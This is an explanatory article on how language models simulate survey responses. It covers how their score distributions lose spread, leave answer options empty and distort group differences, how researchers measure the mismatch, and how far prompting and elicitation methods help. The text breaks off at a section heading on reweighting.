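# Calibration and manual review of survey score distributions simulated with large language models

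## What a simulated survey sample is and how its scores go wrong

A simulated survey sample is a set of survey answers generated by a large language model instead of collected from people. Some call it a silicon sample or a synthetic sample. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which allows it to fill in a questionnaire. Researchers and companies describe an imaginary respondent to the model, ask it a survey question, repeat this for hundreds or thousands of respondents, and read the totals as they would read a poll. They use simulated samples because they are cheaper and faster than surveying people, and can take minutes to produce.

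Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023) under the name "silicon sampling". They had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer as voters from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. Sleegers's *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of such studies, reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real vote choice, but a failure for independents. The test was easy because party nearly determines the vote in US elections, except among independents.

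Two uses have since developed from it, which Sleegers distinguishes in *Synthetic respondents*. The first is predicting how a group as a whole would answer, such as how Republicans aged 30 to 45 would answer a question about immigration. The second is predicting the next answers of a single real person, whose survey history or demographic details go into the prompt. This simulated individual is called a "digital twin". Users often combine the twins' answers, which then also form a simulated survey sample.

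### From personas to a score distribution

A simulated survey starts with personas, which describe the respondents the model has to answer as. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated rerun of a Korean shopping experiment, used personas such as a single man of 28 with no monthly income who buys five packs of instant noodles a week, is fairly interested in them and slightly dislikes adventure. The question and its answer options follow in the prompt. The model returns an answer, in this case one number for the brand and one for the number of packs. A researcher repeats this for every persona, often several times, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may give different answers to the same prompt.

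Then the researcher counts. If *n* simulated respondents answer a question and *n*ₖ of them choose option *k*, that option has the share

*q*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *n*,

and the list of shares over all the options is the score distribution. The target distribution, with shares *p*ₖ, is the score distribution that the human population of interest would give to the same question. Nobody observes it directly. A good survey of people estimates it, with errors of its own: a share of 50% carries a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points among 1,000 randomly chosen people, and about 7 points among 50.

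Calibration here means any adjustment that brings simulated score distributions, or estimates made from them, closer to human ones. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word to mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. A model could be calibrated in this sense for every respondent and still produce a bad distribution if it always answered with its best guess.

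A score distribution also describes only one question, while many people run surveys to learn how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of the population would say yes to each of two questions, with 40% saying yes to both and 40% saying no to both. The correlation between the two answers is then 0.6. If half of the simulated respondents also say yes to each question, but their two answers are independent, both score distributions are exactly right and the correlation is zero. Adjusting each distribution separately does not correct the missing correlation.

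### A five-point item

In an invented example, people rate the statement "The service was worth its price" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a language model rates it on behalf of a simulated sample.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans (*p*) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Simulation (*q*) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
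| Humans, running total | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Simulation, running total | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean is the sum of each score times its share. The human mean is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.75 = 3.15, and the simulated mean is 0.20 + 1.65 + 1.40 = 3.25. A manager who received only the means would see a gap of 0.1 points and have no reason to question the simulation.

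The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.19 for the humans and 0.62 for the simulation, so the simulation loses about half of the spread. A quarter of the people gave one of the two extreme scores, but no simulated respondent did. Both scores are therefore empty categories, which are answer options that some people choose but no simulated respondent does. If the manager counts the fives as likely loyal customers, the simulation estimates their share at 0%, while the true figure is 15%.

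Total variation distance measures the whole mismatch. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ| = ½ × 0.70 = 0.35.

For the two distributions to match, 35% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answer. This measure doesn't depend on how far each answer moves, so a respondent who should have said 5 counts the same whether they said 4 or 1. That is right for a list of brands, but on a rating scale it discards information about the size of the error.

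The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the scores into account. On a scale with steps of one point it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two running totals:

W = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.50 scale points.

This is the smallest average distance, over all respondents, that answers must move for the distributions to match. It is never smaller than the difference between the means. Here that difference is 0.10, so the other 0.40 comes from the shape of the distribution.

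A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with the midpoint between them, *m*ₖ = (*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ).

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and is 0.17 for the five-point item. Like total variation distance, it ignores the order of the options.

Pollsters mostly report average absolute error instead. Pew Research Center (2023), a large US polling organisation, illustrates absolute error with the 2020 election, in which Donald Trump won 47% of the vote. A survey that put the figure at 42% has an absolute error of 5 points. For the five-point item, the average error across the options is 14 points. For a question with *K* options, total variation distance equals *K*/2 times the average error, so a distance of 0.35 corresponds to an average error of 14 points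 with five options and 35 points with two. An average error of 7 points therefore means a much larger total variation distance on a question with many options than on a yes-or-no question, which makes average errors hard to compare directly between studies that used different questions.

### Good averages and missing spread

An early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the details of real respondents from the 2016 and 2020 ANES, had it answer as each of them, and compared its answers with theirs. The questions were feeling thermometers, which ask how warmly someone feels towards a social or political group. The overall averages were close, but the simulated scores varied too little, as with the five-point item.

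The simulation was worse at reproducing relationships between variables. Bisbee and colleagues regressed the thermometer scores on the respondents' characteristics. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) reports that the simulated data gave a significantly different relationship in 48% of cases, and that nearly a third of those had the wrong sign. That is roughly 15% of all the relationships. A wrong sign could mean, for example, that the simulation shows older people feeling warmer towards a group when they actually feel cooler. The results also drifted over three months, although the procedure stayed the same.

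ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but digital twins built with its successors also estimated public opinion poorly in a Pew Research Center study from September 2026. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) examined whether twins built from profile information could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls, and how the results changed with the AI model. The twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* adds that they made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

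The clearest case of lost spread is when nearly all simulated respondents give the same answer. On most opinion questions, some people disagree with the majority, and pollsters ask largely to find out how many. Pew has a stake in the outcome because its work is surveying people, but its findings point in the same direction as the academic work.

Moon and colleagues offer the closest look at how newer models' answers lose spread, because their human data had never been public and is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. In 2010 the research group asked 52 Koreans in their twenties to imagine a week's grocery shopping. Each saw 12 promotions, in which one of three noodle brands came with a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift or a prize draw. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. Sixteen years later the researchers gave the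 same tasks to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with personas that matched the original respondents.

The baseline prediction for every promotion was the distribution of human answers pooled from all 12 promotions. This prediction is the same whichever offer the shopper saw, so a model that responds sensibly to the offer ought to come closer to the human answers for each promotion.

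| Question | Measure | Pooled human answers | Best model | Models closer than the pooled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy or not | JSD | 0.001 | 0.003 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 10 |
| Which brand | JSD | 0.074 | 0.014 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 5 of 10 |
| How many packs | Wasserstein | 0.641 | 1.467 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 10 |

The best model predicted well which promotions would draw people to which brand. Across the promotions, its brand shares had a correlation of 0.957 with the human ones. The prompt helped by giving each respondent's own stated preferences among the three brands, in per cent, which few simulations include.

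Four of the ten models chose to buy something every time. Their average error on this decision was still only 4.8 percentage points, because people also bought about 95% of the time. But since these models never chose "no purchase", their answers can't show a shop which offers lead more people to buy. GPT-5.2 and two of the Qwen models did vary their answers, but they tended to buy less under the promotions where people bought more.

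The number of packs is the hardest case. For it, Moon and colleagues add a second baseline, an artificial prediction that assigns every respondent the human mean for that promotion. This prediction has the correct mean but no spread, and its Wasserstein distance is 2.665. Eight of the ten models scored between the pooled answers and this prediction, seven of them closer to this prediction, and the other two scored worse than both.

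Moon and colleagues conclude that the models adjust their averages to the promotion but let the spread collapse. This is clearly right for some models. Qwen3-VL-8B missed the human mean by 0.73 packs on average, while its distance was 1.81, so most of the distance must come from the shape of its distribution. The conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because its error in the mean (1.43) accounts for almost the whole distance (1.47), as happens when answers are mostly too high or mostly too low. The models' means were also not good by the pooled standard, since the pooled answers missed the human means by only 0.58 packs, less than any model did.

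The pooled answers are a demanding and partly unfair baseline, though, because they come from the same 52 people whose answers serve as the test, the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, and anyone who has such answers has already done the survey. The evidence is also narrow, covering one product and 52 young respondents. Still, the comparison shows that a model can react to the right details in the prompt and end up further from the human distribution as a result. The form of the prompt also mattered. Averaged over models and questions, the divergence was 0.237 when the persona was given as a list of labelled fields and 0.283 when the same facts were given as prose. The average rose from 0.264 to 0.290 when the model had to write out structured reasoning before it answered.

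### Answers that no simulated respondent gives

Empty categories also appear in surveys on topics other than noodles. In 2025 the data journalist G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight compared simulated answers with a real poll on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress. About 3% of people chose "don't know", but simulated respondents almost never did, according to results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). For questions that let respondents tick several options, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies a group of options that more than 5% of people selected but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents did.

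Verasight sells surveys of people, so it too has something to gain from such results. But the error is easy to check by counting the answers. It is particularly damaging for someone studying a minority view, a rare complaint or ignorance of an issue, because those are the answers that go missing. It is also hard to repair, because a share of zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

### Differences between groups

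Lost spread and exaggerated group differences can both result from a model giving its best guess for each persona. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a proposal. A model with these figures that picks the most likely answer for each persona will have everyone in A agree and everyone in B disagree. It will get 65% of the individuals right. If it instead drew answers at random in each group's proportions, it would get only 55% right on average. A developer who tunes a simulation for individual accuracy will therefore favour the best guess.

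The simulated distribution is badly wrong even though the total is close. Overall agreement is 50% in the simulation and 55% in reality, an error many pollsters would accept. But the errors within the groups are 30 and 40 points, and the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 100.

Real models seem to do something like this with party affiliation. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that, on every issue they examined, models rely heavily on the partisanship stated in a persona, so the simulated opinions largely reproduce stereotypes of what each party thinks. Accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. This counts against some researchers' hope that the method would be most useful for groups that surveys struggle to reach.

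The errors do not always go in this direction. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026) reports that THESEUS, a digital-twin system, was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model pulled every group towards an even split, which made the parties look more alike than they are. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, whereas a tenfold increase in a sample of people would cut the sampling error by a factor of about three. The error comes from the distribution the model draws from, which a larger sample only estimates more precisely.

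*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) explains the disagreement by covering more topics. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology use. It examined differences by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models understated or exaggerated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, and exaggerated other differences by education, sex and race. Two models could misrepresent the same group on the same question in different ways.

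Ratto compared the models' persona-based answers for each group with a baseline similar to the pooled answers in the noodle study. The baseline gave every group the survey's average answer, and so assumed that groups did not differ, yet it was more accurate than the models. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a policy survey most needs to hear from. Because the direction of the error changes with the topic, a correction that always draws the groups closer together would improve the estimates on some questions and worsen them on others.

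## Prompt conditioning and the form of the answer

The easiest way to change a simulated score distribution is to change the prompt. Prompt conditioning means putting information about the respondent, the group or known answers into the prompt to shift the model's answers. The elicitation format is the form the model's answer must take: one choice, a probability for each option, or free text scored afterwards.

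Both act on the same quantity. If a share *w*(*d*) of the simulated respondents has persona *d*, and the model picks option *k* for that persona with probability *q*(*k* | *d*), the expected share of option *k* in the whole sample is

*q*ₖ = Σ *w*(*d*) × *q*(*k* | *d*),

summed over all personas. A better prompt can improve *q*(*k* | *d*), the answers for each persona. It can't repair a sample with the wrong mix of personas.

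### Demographic personas

Most personas list demographic and political facts. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured how much such a list helps a model match human answers. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 5,441 personas and ten questions from the 2020 ANES. Each persona had eight characteristics, including race, age, gender, party, ideology and church attendance. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.090 with the full persona. It rose to 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology and party, and 0.265 with no persona.

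Party and ideology therefore account for a little over half of the improvement. The other six characteristics also brought the overall distribution closer to the human one, but they did little to make each simulated group resemble its human counterpart. So personas can improve the overall match without accurately reproducing the differences between, say, older and younger people. This may be partly because Chapala and colleagues drew each characteristic independently, which produces unlikely combinations such as very conservative Democrats. But Kambhatla and colleagues also found that demographic prompts do not help consistently.

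### Digital twins

Building digital twins from real people's detailed answers might restore the variety that demographic personas lose.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They recruited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt, and GPT-4.1 then answered as that person's "digital twin". The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

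| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts did not reliably improve accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins differ from each other in the same way as the people do, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

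Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5. Only the second pair reflects the difference between the people, but its mean is a point too high. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' mean differed from the human mean by an average of 0.352 human standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the human mean as accurately.

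They also describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The twins varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than the humans for 154 outcomes. They were stereotyped: their answers were on average 0.132 of the scale away from those of a persona with the same demographics, but 0.252 away from those of the actual person. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were more favourable to technology than the humans, for instance more accepting of hiring algorithms, and more trusting of other people. They were also too rational and too well informed, with near-perfect answers to knowledge questions.

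The comparison behind the second distortion is somewhat harsh, because people's answers are partly random and even an ideal twin would make some errors in predicting them. The result for the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, is more worrying. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result was in the model's training data. If so, success on a famous survey question is weak evidence of success on an unfamiliar one. Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem, and the best correlation in any set-up was 0.232.

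Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had more success with richer material. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives and views for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. For the 2026 revision of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the role of each participant and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, and their consistency shows how accurately anyone could hope to predict their answers.

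| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer as the person | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Standard deviation, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Demographic personas are barely more accurate than predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, which is right 59.3% of the time. The richer prompts halved the distance between the distributions and restored more than half of the missing spread. They also reduced the excessive correlations between questions, which make opinions look more orderly than they are. None of these errors disappeared, though, and the richer prompts brought no improvement in economic games with real money.

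Park and colleagues may have found so much more than Peng and colleagues because they used a newer model, or because their prompts had more to do with the test. They removed questions that closely duplicated the test questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten test questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Many of Peng and colleagues' studies asked people to react to material that was new to them, on which earlier answers may have little bearing. Twins are therefore most promising for further questions on subjects that the people they simulate have already discussed. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, an expense that makes sense only if the twins will answer many later questions.

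### From one questionnaire to another

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, controlled how closely the information in the prompt related to the test. They gave a model one person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it fill in a different one. They did this for 40 people from the same panel as in the funhouse study, with 139 combinations of questionnaires. They then checked whether the simulated scores on the two questionnaires had the same correlation as the human scores.

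The three models tested, all of which anyone can download, predicted fairly well which questionnaires go together. Across the 139 combinations, the simulated and human correlations correlated at 0.70 to 0.73 and had the same sign in 83% to 87% of cases. The models predicted the sizes of the correlations much less reliably. In the largest group, 75 combinations of rather distantly related questionnaires, the human correlations had a standard deviation of 0.146, while the models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.30. Guessing the average human correlation every time would have been more accurate. For individual people, the twins' scores correlated with the real ones at only 0.15 to 0.21 on average, about as low as in the funhouse study.

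The persona was still necessary. Without one, Meta's Llama 3.1 put 60% of its answers to a six-item scale on the midpoint and never chose a 2 or a 4. With one person's personality answers in the prompt, it used nearly the whole scale. A common alternative is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. This adds variety without matching the answers to the right people, and it increased the error in the correlations for all three models.

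Giving the model more information about a person usually improved its predictions, but the relevance of that information mattered more. For all 13 scores compared, Llama 3.1 predicted a person's score better from answers to 14 questionnaires than it did, on average, from answers to a single one. For ten of those scores, however, the best single questionnaire gave better predictions than all 14 together.

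Lee and Wang also compared three successive Llama releases on 14 combinations of questionnaires. Their summary says that the newest, Llama 3.3, was the worst on two of three measures, but by their own figures it was the worst on all three.

| Release | Correlation with the human pattern | Same sign | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | 13 of 14 | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.696 | 13 of 14 | 0.320 |
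| Llama 3.3 | 0.649 | 10 of 14 | 0.403 |

With so few combinations, the ranking could easily change. But a company that has tested its simulation on one release has no reason to assume the next will do at least as well.

### Known human answers and shares

A researcher who has no detailed profiles may still know how people answered related questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, put such answers into prompts for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. They named an archived Pew survey, gave one answer from a randomly chosen respondent and asked for that respondent's answer to another question, specifying that they wanted the recorded answer, not the most correct or socially desirable one.

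Adding the known answer improved the predictions on average for questions about economic policy, personal finances and expectations for 2050, but made them much worse for questions about men and women. For the whole population, Jev estimated that 61.3% saw men and women as similar in their workplace abilities, close to the true 63.3% and one of its best estimates. Adding the seemingly relevant fact that respondents described themselves as having traditional values produced some of its worst estimates. It predicted 19.7% for traditional women and 16% for traditional men, while the survey found 62.4% and 56%.

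A simulation can also use known population shares. Suppose a survey has established that 70% of people have a savings account, and the model estimates that 80% of savers and 30% of other people have a retirement account. The estimate for the whole population is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. The known share sets the proportion of savers, but any error in the 80% or the 30% still affects the estimate.

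Simulating survey responses is harder when only aggregate population figures are available. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) distinguishes between simulations that start from individual demographic records and those in which a model must create an entire population from aggregate statistics. In the second case, the model must also generate the combinations of characteristics, which can be wrong even if every total is right.

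If the prompt includes last year's results for the same question, a close match may mean only that the model has copied them. A fair test needs a held-out item, which is a question whose known human answers were not used in the prompt or in any other adjustment.

### Prompts against socially desirable answers

Some prompts target a particular bias, such as the tendency of language models to choose socially approved answers, as people do when they want to make a good impression. Chapala and colleagues measured this bias with a signed gap, which is positive if the simulated sample leans further towards the approved answer than the human sample does. For a question with unordered options, the gap is the share of the simulated sample that chose the approved answer minus the share of the human sample that did. The average gap over nine questions was 0.22 for the small version of Llama 3.1, 0.12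 for the large version and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

They tried four changes to the prompt:

- asking what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think", with more neutral wording for some questions;
- reversing the question, so that agreement became disagreement;
- an introduction that called for logic and objectivity;
- an introduction that called for sincerity and promised not to judge.

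Asking for sincere answers, which is standard in surveys of people on sensitive subjects, did not reliably help any model. For GPT-4.1-mini, it increased the average size of the gap by 0.065, and asking for logical answers increased it by 0.042. Reversing the questions gave erratic results, partly because it is hard to reverse a question without changing its meaning. For example, the opposite of a family in which the man works and the woman looks after the home could be one in which they swap roles or one in which they share both roles.

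The third-person question worked best, and it was more reliable without the other wording changes. It reduced the gap by about a fifth for the small Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini but had no reliable effect for the large Llama model.

Such a prompt can also backfire. On gay marriage, this model already chose the approved answer, "favor", less often than people did, and the full rewording reduced that share further. Anyone using the prompt therefore needs to know the direction of the error first, which requires human answers to that question or at least to similar ones. The cause of the error is also uncertain. The approved answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so some of what looks like social desirability bias may be a political lean. When Chapala and colleagues tried the rewording on ten World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, only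 two met their standard for reduced bias in all three countries.

### Imitating people or estimating a population

A language model can answer as one person after another, or it can directly estimate how a population would answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks emulation and estimation, and argues that confusing them explains many of the conflicting results about simulated surveys.

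They compared three pairs of models on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, for the public as a whole and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a post-trained model, trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, as ordinary chatbots are. For emulation, the models answered in free text as if in an interview, and another model matched each reply to one of four options. For estimation, the models gave the share of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

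| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Assigning 25% to each of the four options gives a distance of 0.271. All three post-trained models did much worse when they imitated people one at a time. Two of them more than halved their error when they estimated the shares directly. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation test, had the smallest error, 0.142.

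Base models were better at imitation than post-trained models, though by this measure they were hardly better than equal shares. Their advantage is clearer in the Wasserstein distance, which was 0.42 to 0.46 for base models and 0.58 for equal shares, because their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. Their replies were also far more varied than those of the post-trained models, which repeated themselves even at a high temperature.

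Base models reduced the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether simulations exaggerate group differences, but not why the same model exaggerates them on some topics and understates them on others.

The models are small and the questions come from a single survey. The matching of replies to options had only moderate to good agreement with a human expert (Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which adds error to the emulation results but not to the estimates. Outside researchers cannot make the comparison for the largest models because their developers do not release the base versions.

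Wu and Xiao requested six direct estimates for whole populations without supplying any known answers. The errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points and averaged 10.6, and it's impossible to tell from the estimates alone which ones are accurate. A list of shares also contains no respondents, so a bank can't use it to find out how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. Wu and Xiao tried to fill this gap by adding each possible answer to one question to the prompt for the next and multiplying the model's probabilities, which gives a share for every combination of answers. These shares changed in both cases where they reversed the order of two questions, although probabilities that described one real population would give the same result in either order.

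### Semantic similarity rating

Free-text answers can keep individual respondents without forcing each of them into a single number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, called semantic similarity rating, developed at the data-science firm PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive.

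The model first takes a persona and a product idea and generates a short reaction, such as "I'd probably buy it. I like that it's easy to use." An embedding model then converts this reaction into a vector *v*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

The researchers have also written a reference statement for each point on the scale, from very unlikely to buy (1) to very likely (5). The same program turns these into vectors *u*₁ to *u*₅. The cosine similarity between the reaction and the statement for point *r* is

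*s*ᵣ = (*v* · *u*ᵣ) / (|*v*| |*u*ᵣ|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. To convert the five similarities into a distribution, Maier and colleagues subtract the smallest from each and divide by the total:

*p*ᵣ = (*s*ᵣ − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / Σ (*s*ⱼ − *s*ₘᵢₙ).

They repeat this with six sets of reference statements and average the results. The average over all simulated respondents is the score distribution.

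*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) reports the similarities for a hesitant reply that begins "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need". The table converts them to shares with the formula above and with Vera Pichardo's formula, which rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and makes each share proportional to exp(rescaled similarity / 0.2).

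| Scale point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| After subtracting the smallest | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Share by Maier and colleagues' formula | 0.200 | 0.131 | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Share by Vera Pichardo's formula | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.938 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The raw similarities are almost equal, so without the subtraction every score would receive between 19% and 21%. With it, the midpoint correctly receives the most weight, but a 1 receives more than a 2 because the method has no information about the order of the scale. The midpoint receives 64% under one formula and 94% under the other, so the spread of the final distribution depends partly on the researcher's choice of formula, and not only on how much the simulated respondents differ.

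### The 57 product surveys

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 human participants in total. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, answered in three formats: a single number, free text that the same model then rated, and free text with semantic similarity rating.

| Format | GPT-4o: similarity | GPT-4o: attainment | Gemini: similarity | Gemini: attainment |
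| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single number | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Text rated by the same model | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

Similarity here is one minus the largest gap between the running totals of the two distributions. When the models had to give a number, they mostly chose 3, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. Prompts that pushed the models towards higher scores made the distributions slightly more similar but worsened the ranking of products. Semantic similarity rating improved both. Even so, a similarity of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds, because the invented five-point item about value for money also scores 0.80 despite having two empty categories.

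The claim that the method reaches 90% of human test–retest reliability comes from the attainment column, which covers only the average score of each product. Maier and colleagues estimated human reliability by randomly splitting the participants in each survey into two halves and correlating the product averages of the two halves, rather than by surveying anyone twice. They then divided the correlation between simulated and human averages by this figure. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human averages was 0.72, which implies a correlation of about 0.80 between the human halves. The 90% is therefore not the share of answers that were right or a measure of how closely the distributions matched.

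Scores above 100% are possible, although Maier and colleagues describe 100% as the maximum. Both human halves contain sampling error, which lowers the correlation between them. A perfect prediction has no such error, so it could reach a correlation of √0.80, or about 0.89, with one half. Measured against 0.89, GPT-4o attained about 81%. This is still useful for a company that wants to pick the most promising of many ideas. GPT-4o also beat a conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys, which attained 65%.

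In a further test, Gemini received no demographic information. Its similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its attainment fell from 91% to 16%. Even with the best of the six sets of reference statements, attainment was only 50%. People had given nearly all the products an average close to 4, so a simulation could score well on similarity by producing the typical distribution every time, but it would then be of no use for choosing between products.

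Maier and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no training on human answers, but they adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so human answers played a part. They acknowledge that the statements might work less well elsewhere. They also tried the method with new statements on a second question, which asked how relevant each idea was. It attained 82%, but the participants and products were the same.

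### Reference statements and self-rating

Vera Pichardo tested the scoring step separately, using replies that people had written and rated for the purpose. The wording of the reference statements made the largest difference. Formal statements such as "I am very dissatisfied" led to the correct score for 9 of 17 replies, while lively ones, in which the customer is frustrated, angry and full of regret, did so for 14. In a larger set of 69 replies, the method was right 65% of the time. Accuracy differed widely between topics, at 90% for satisfaction but only 33% for importance, though the topic figures are rough because each is based on just eight to ten replies. A different embedding model raised overall accuracy to 77%.

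A language model that read the replies and scored them directly did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right score for 87% of them and was never off by more than one point. Vera Pichardo still favours semantic similarity rating because of its independence. If the same model writes and scores an answer, its tendencies may affect both steps.

To test this, Vera Pichardo had Claude write 345 replies, each meant to express a particular score, and then rate them. Claude recovered the intended score 73% of the time, against 50% for semantic similarity rating. Its ratings were on average 0.23 points too low, while the other method was almost unbiased. The variance of Claude's errors was about a quarter as large (0.21 against 0.87). Vera Pichardo calls this a fourfold compression and treats it as a warning sign, but it is the variance of the errors, not of the scores, and a good rater should make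 smaller errors. GPT-4o, which had not written the replies, rated them with similar error variance (0.23) and accuracy (75%). The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that self-rating is worse than rating by another language model. It can't rule out a bias that all such models share, because the intended scores came from the instructions to Claude and not from human readers.

Language models score individual texts more accurately than semantic similarity rating does, yet semantic similarity rating produced more realistic distributions in the product surveys. One explanation is that the simulated customers' texts are too alike. An accurate rater would give these texts similar scores, while a method that spreads each text over several scores would hide their similarity. If so, the realistic spread comes from imprecise scoring rather than from realistic variation among the simulated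 customers. Having people rate the simulated texts would help to settle the question, but Maier and colleagues did not do this.

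## Reweighting simulated respondents

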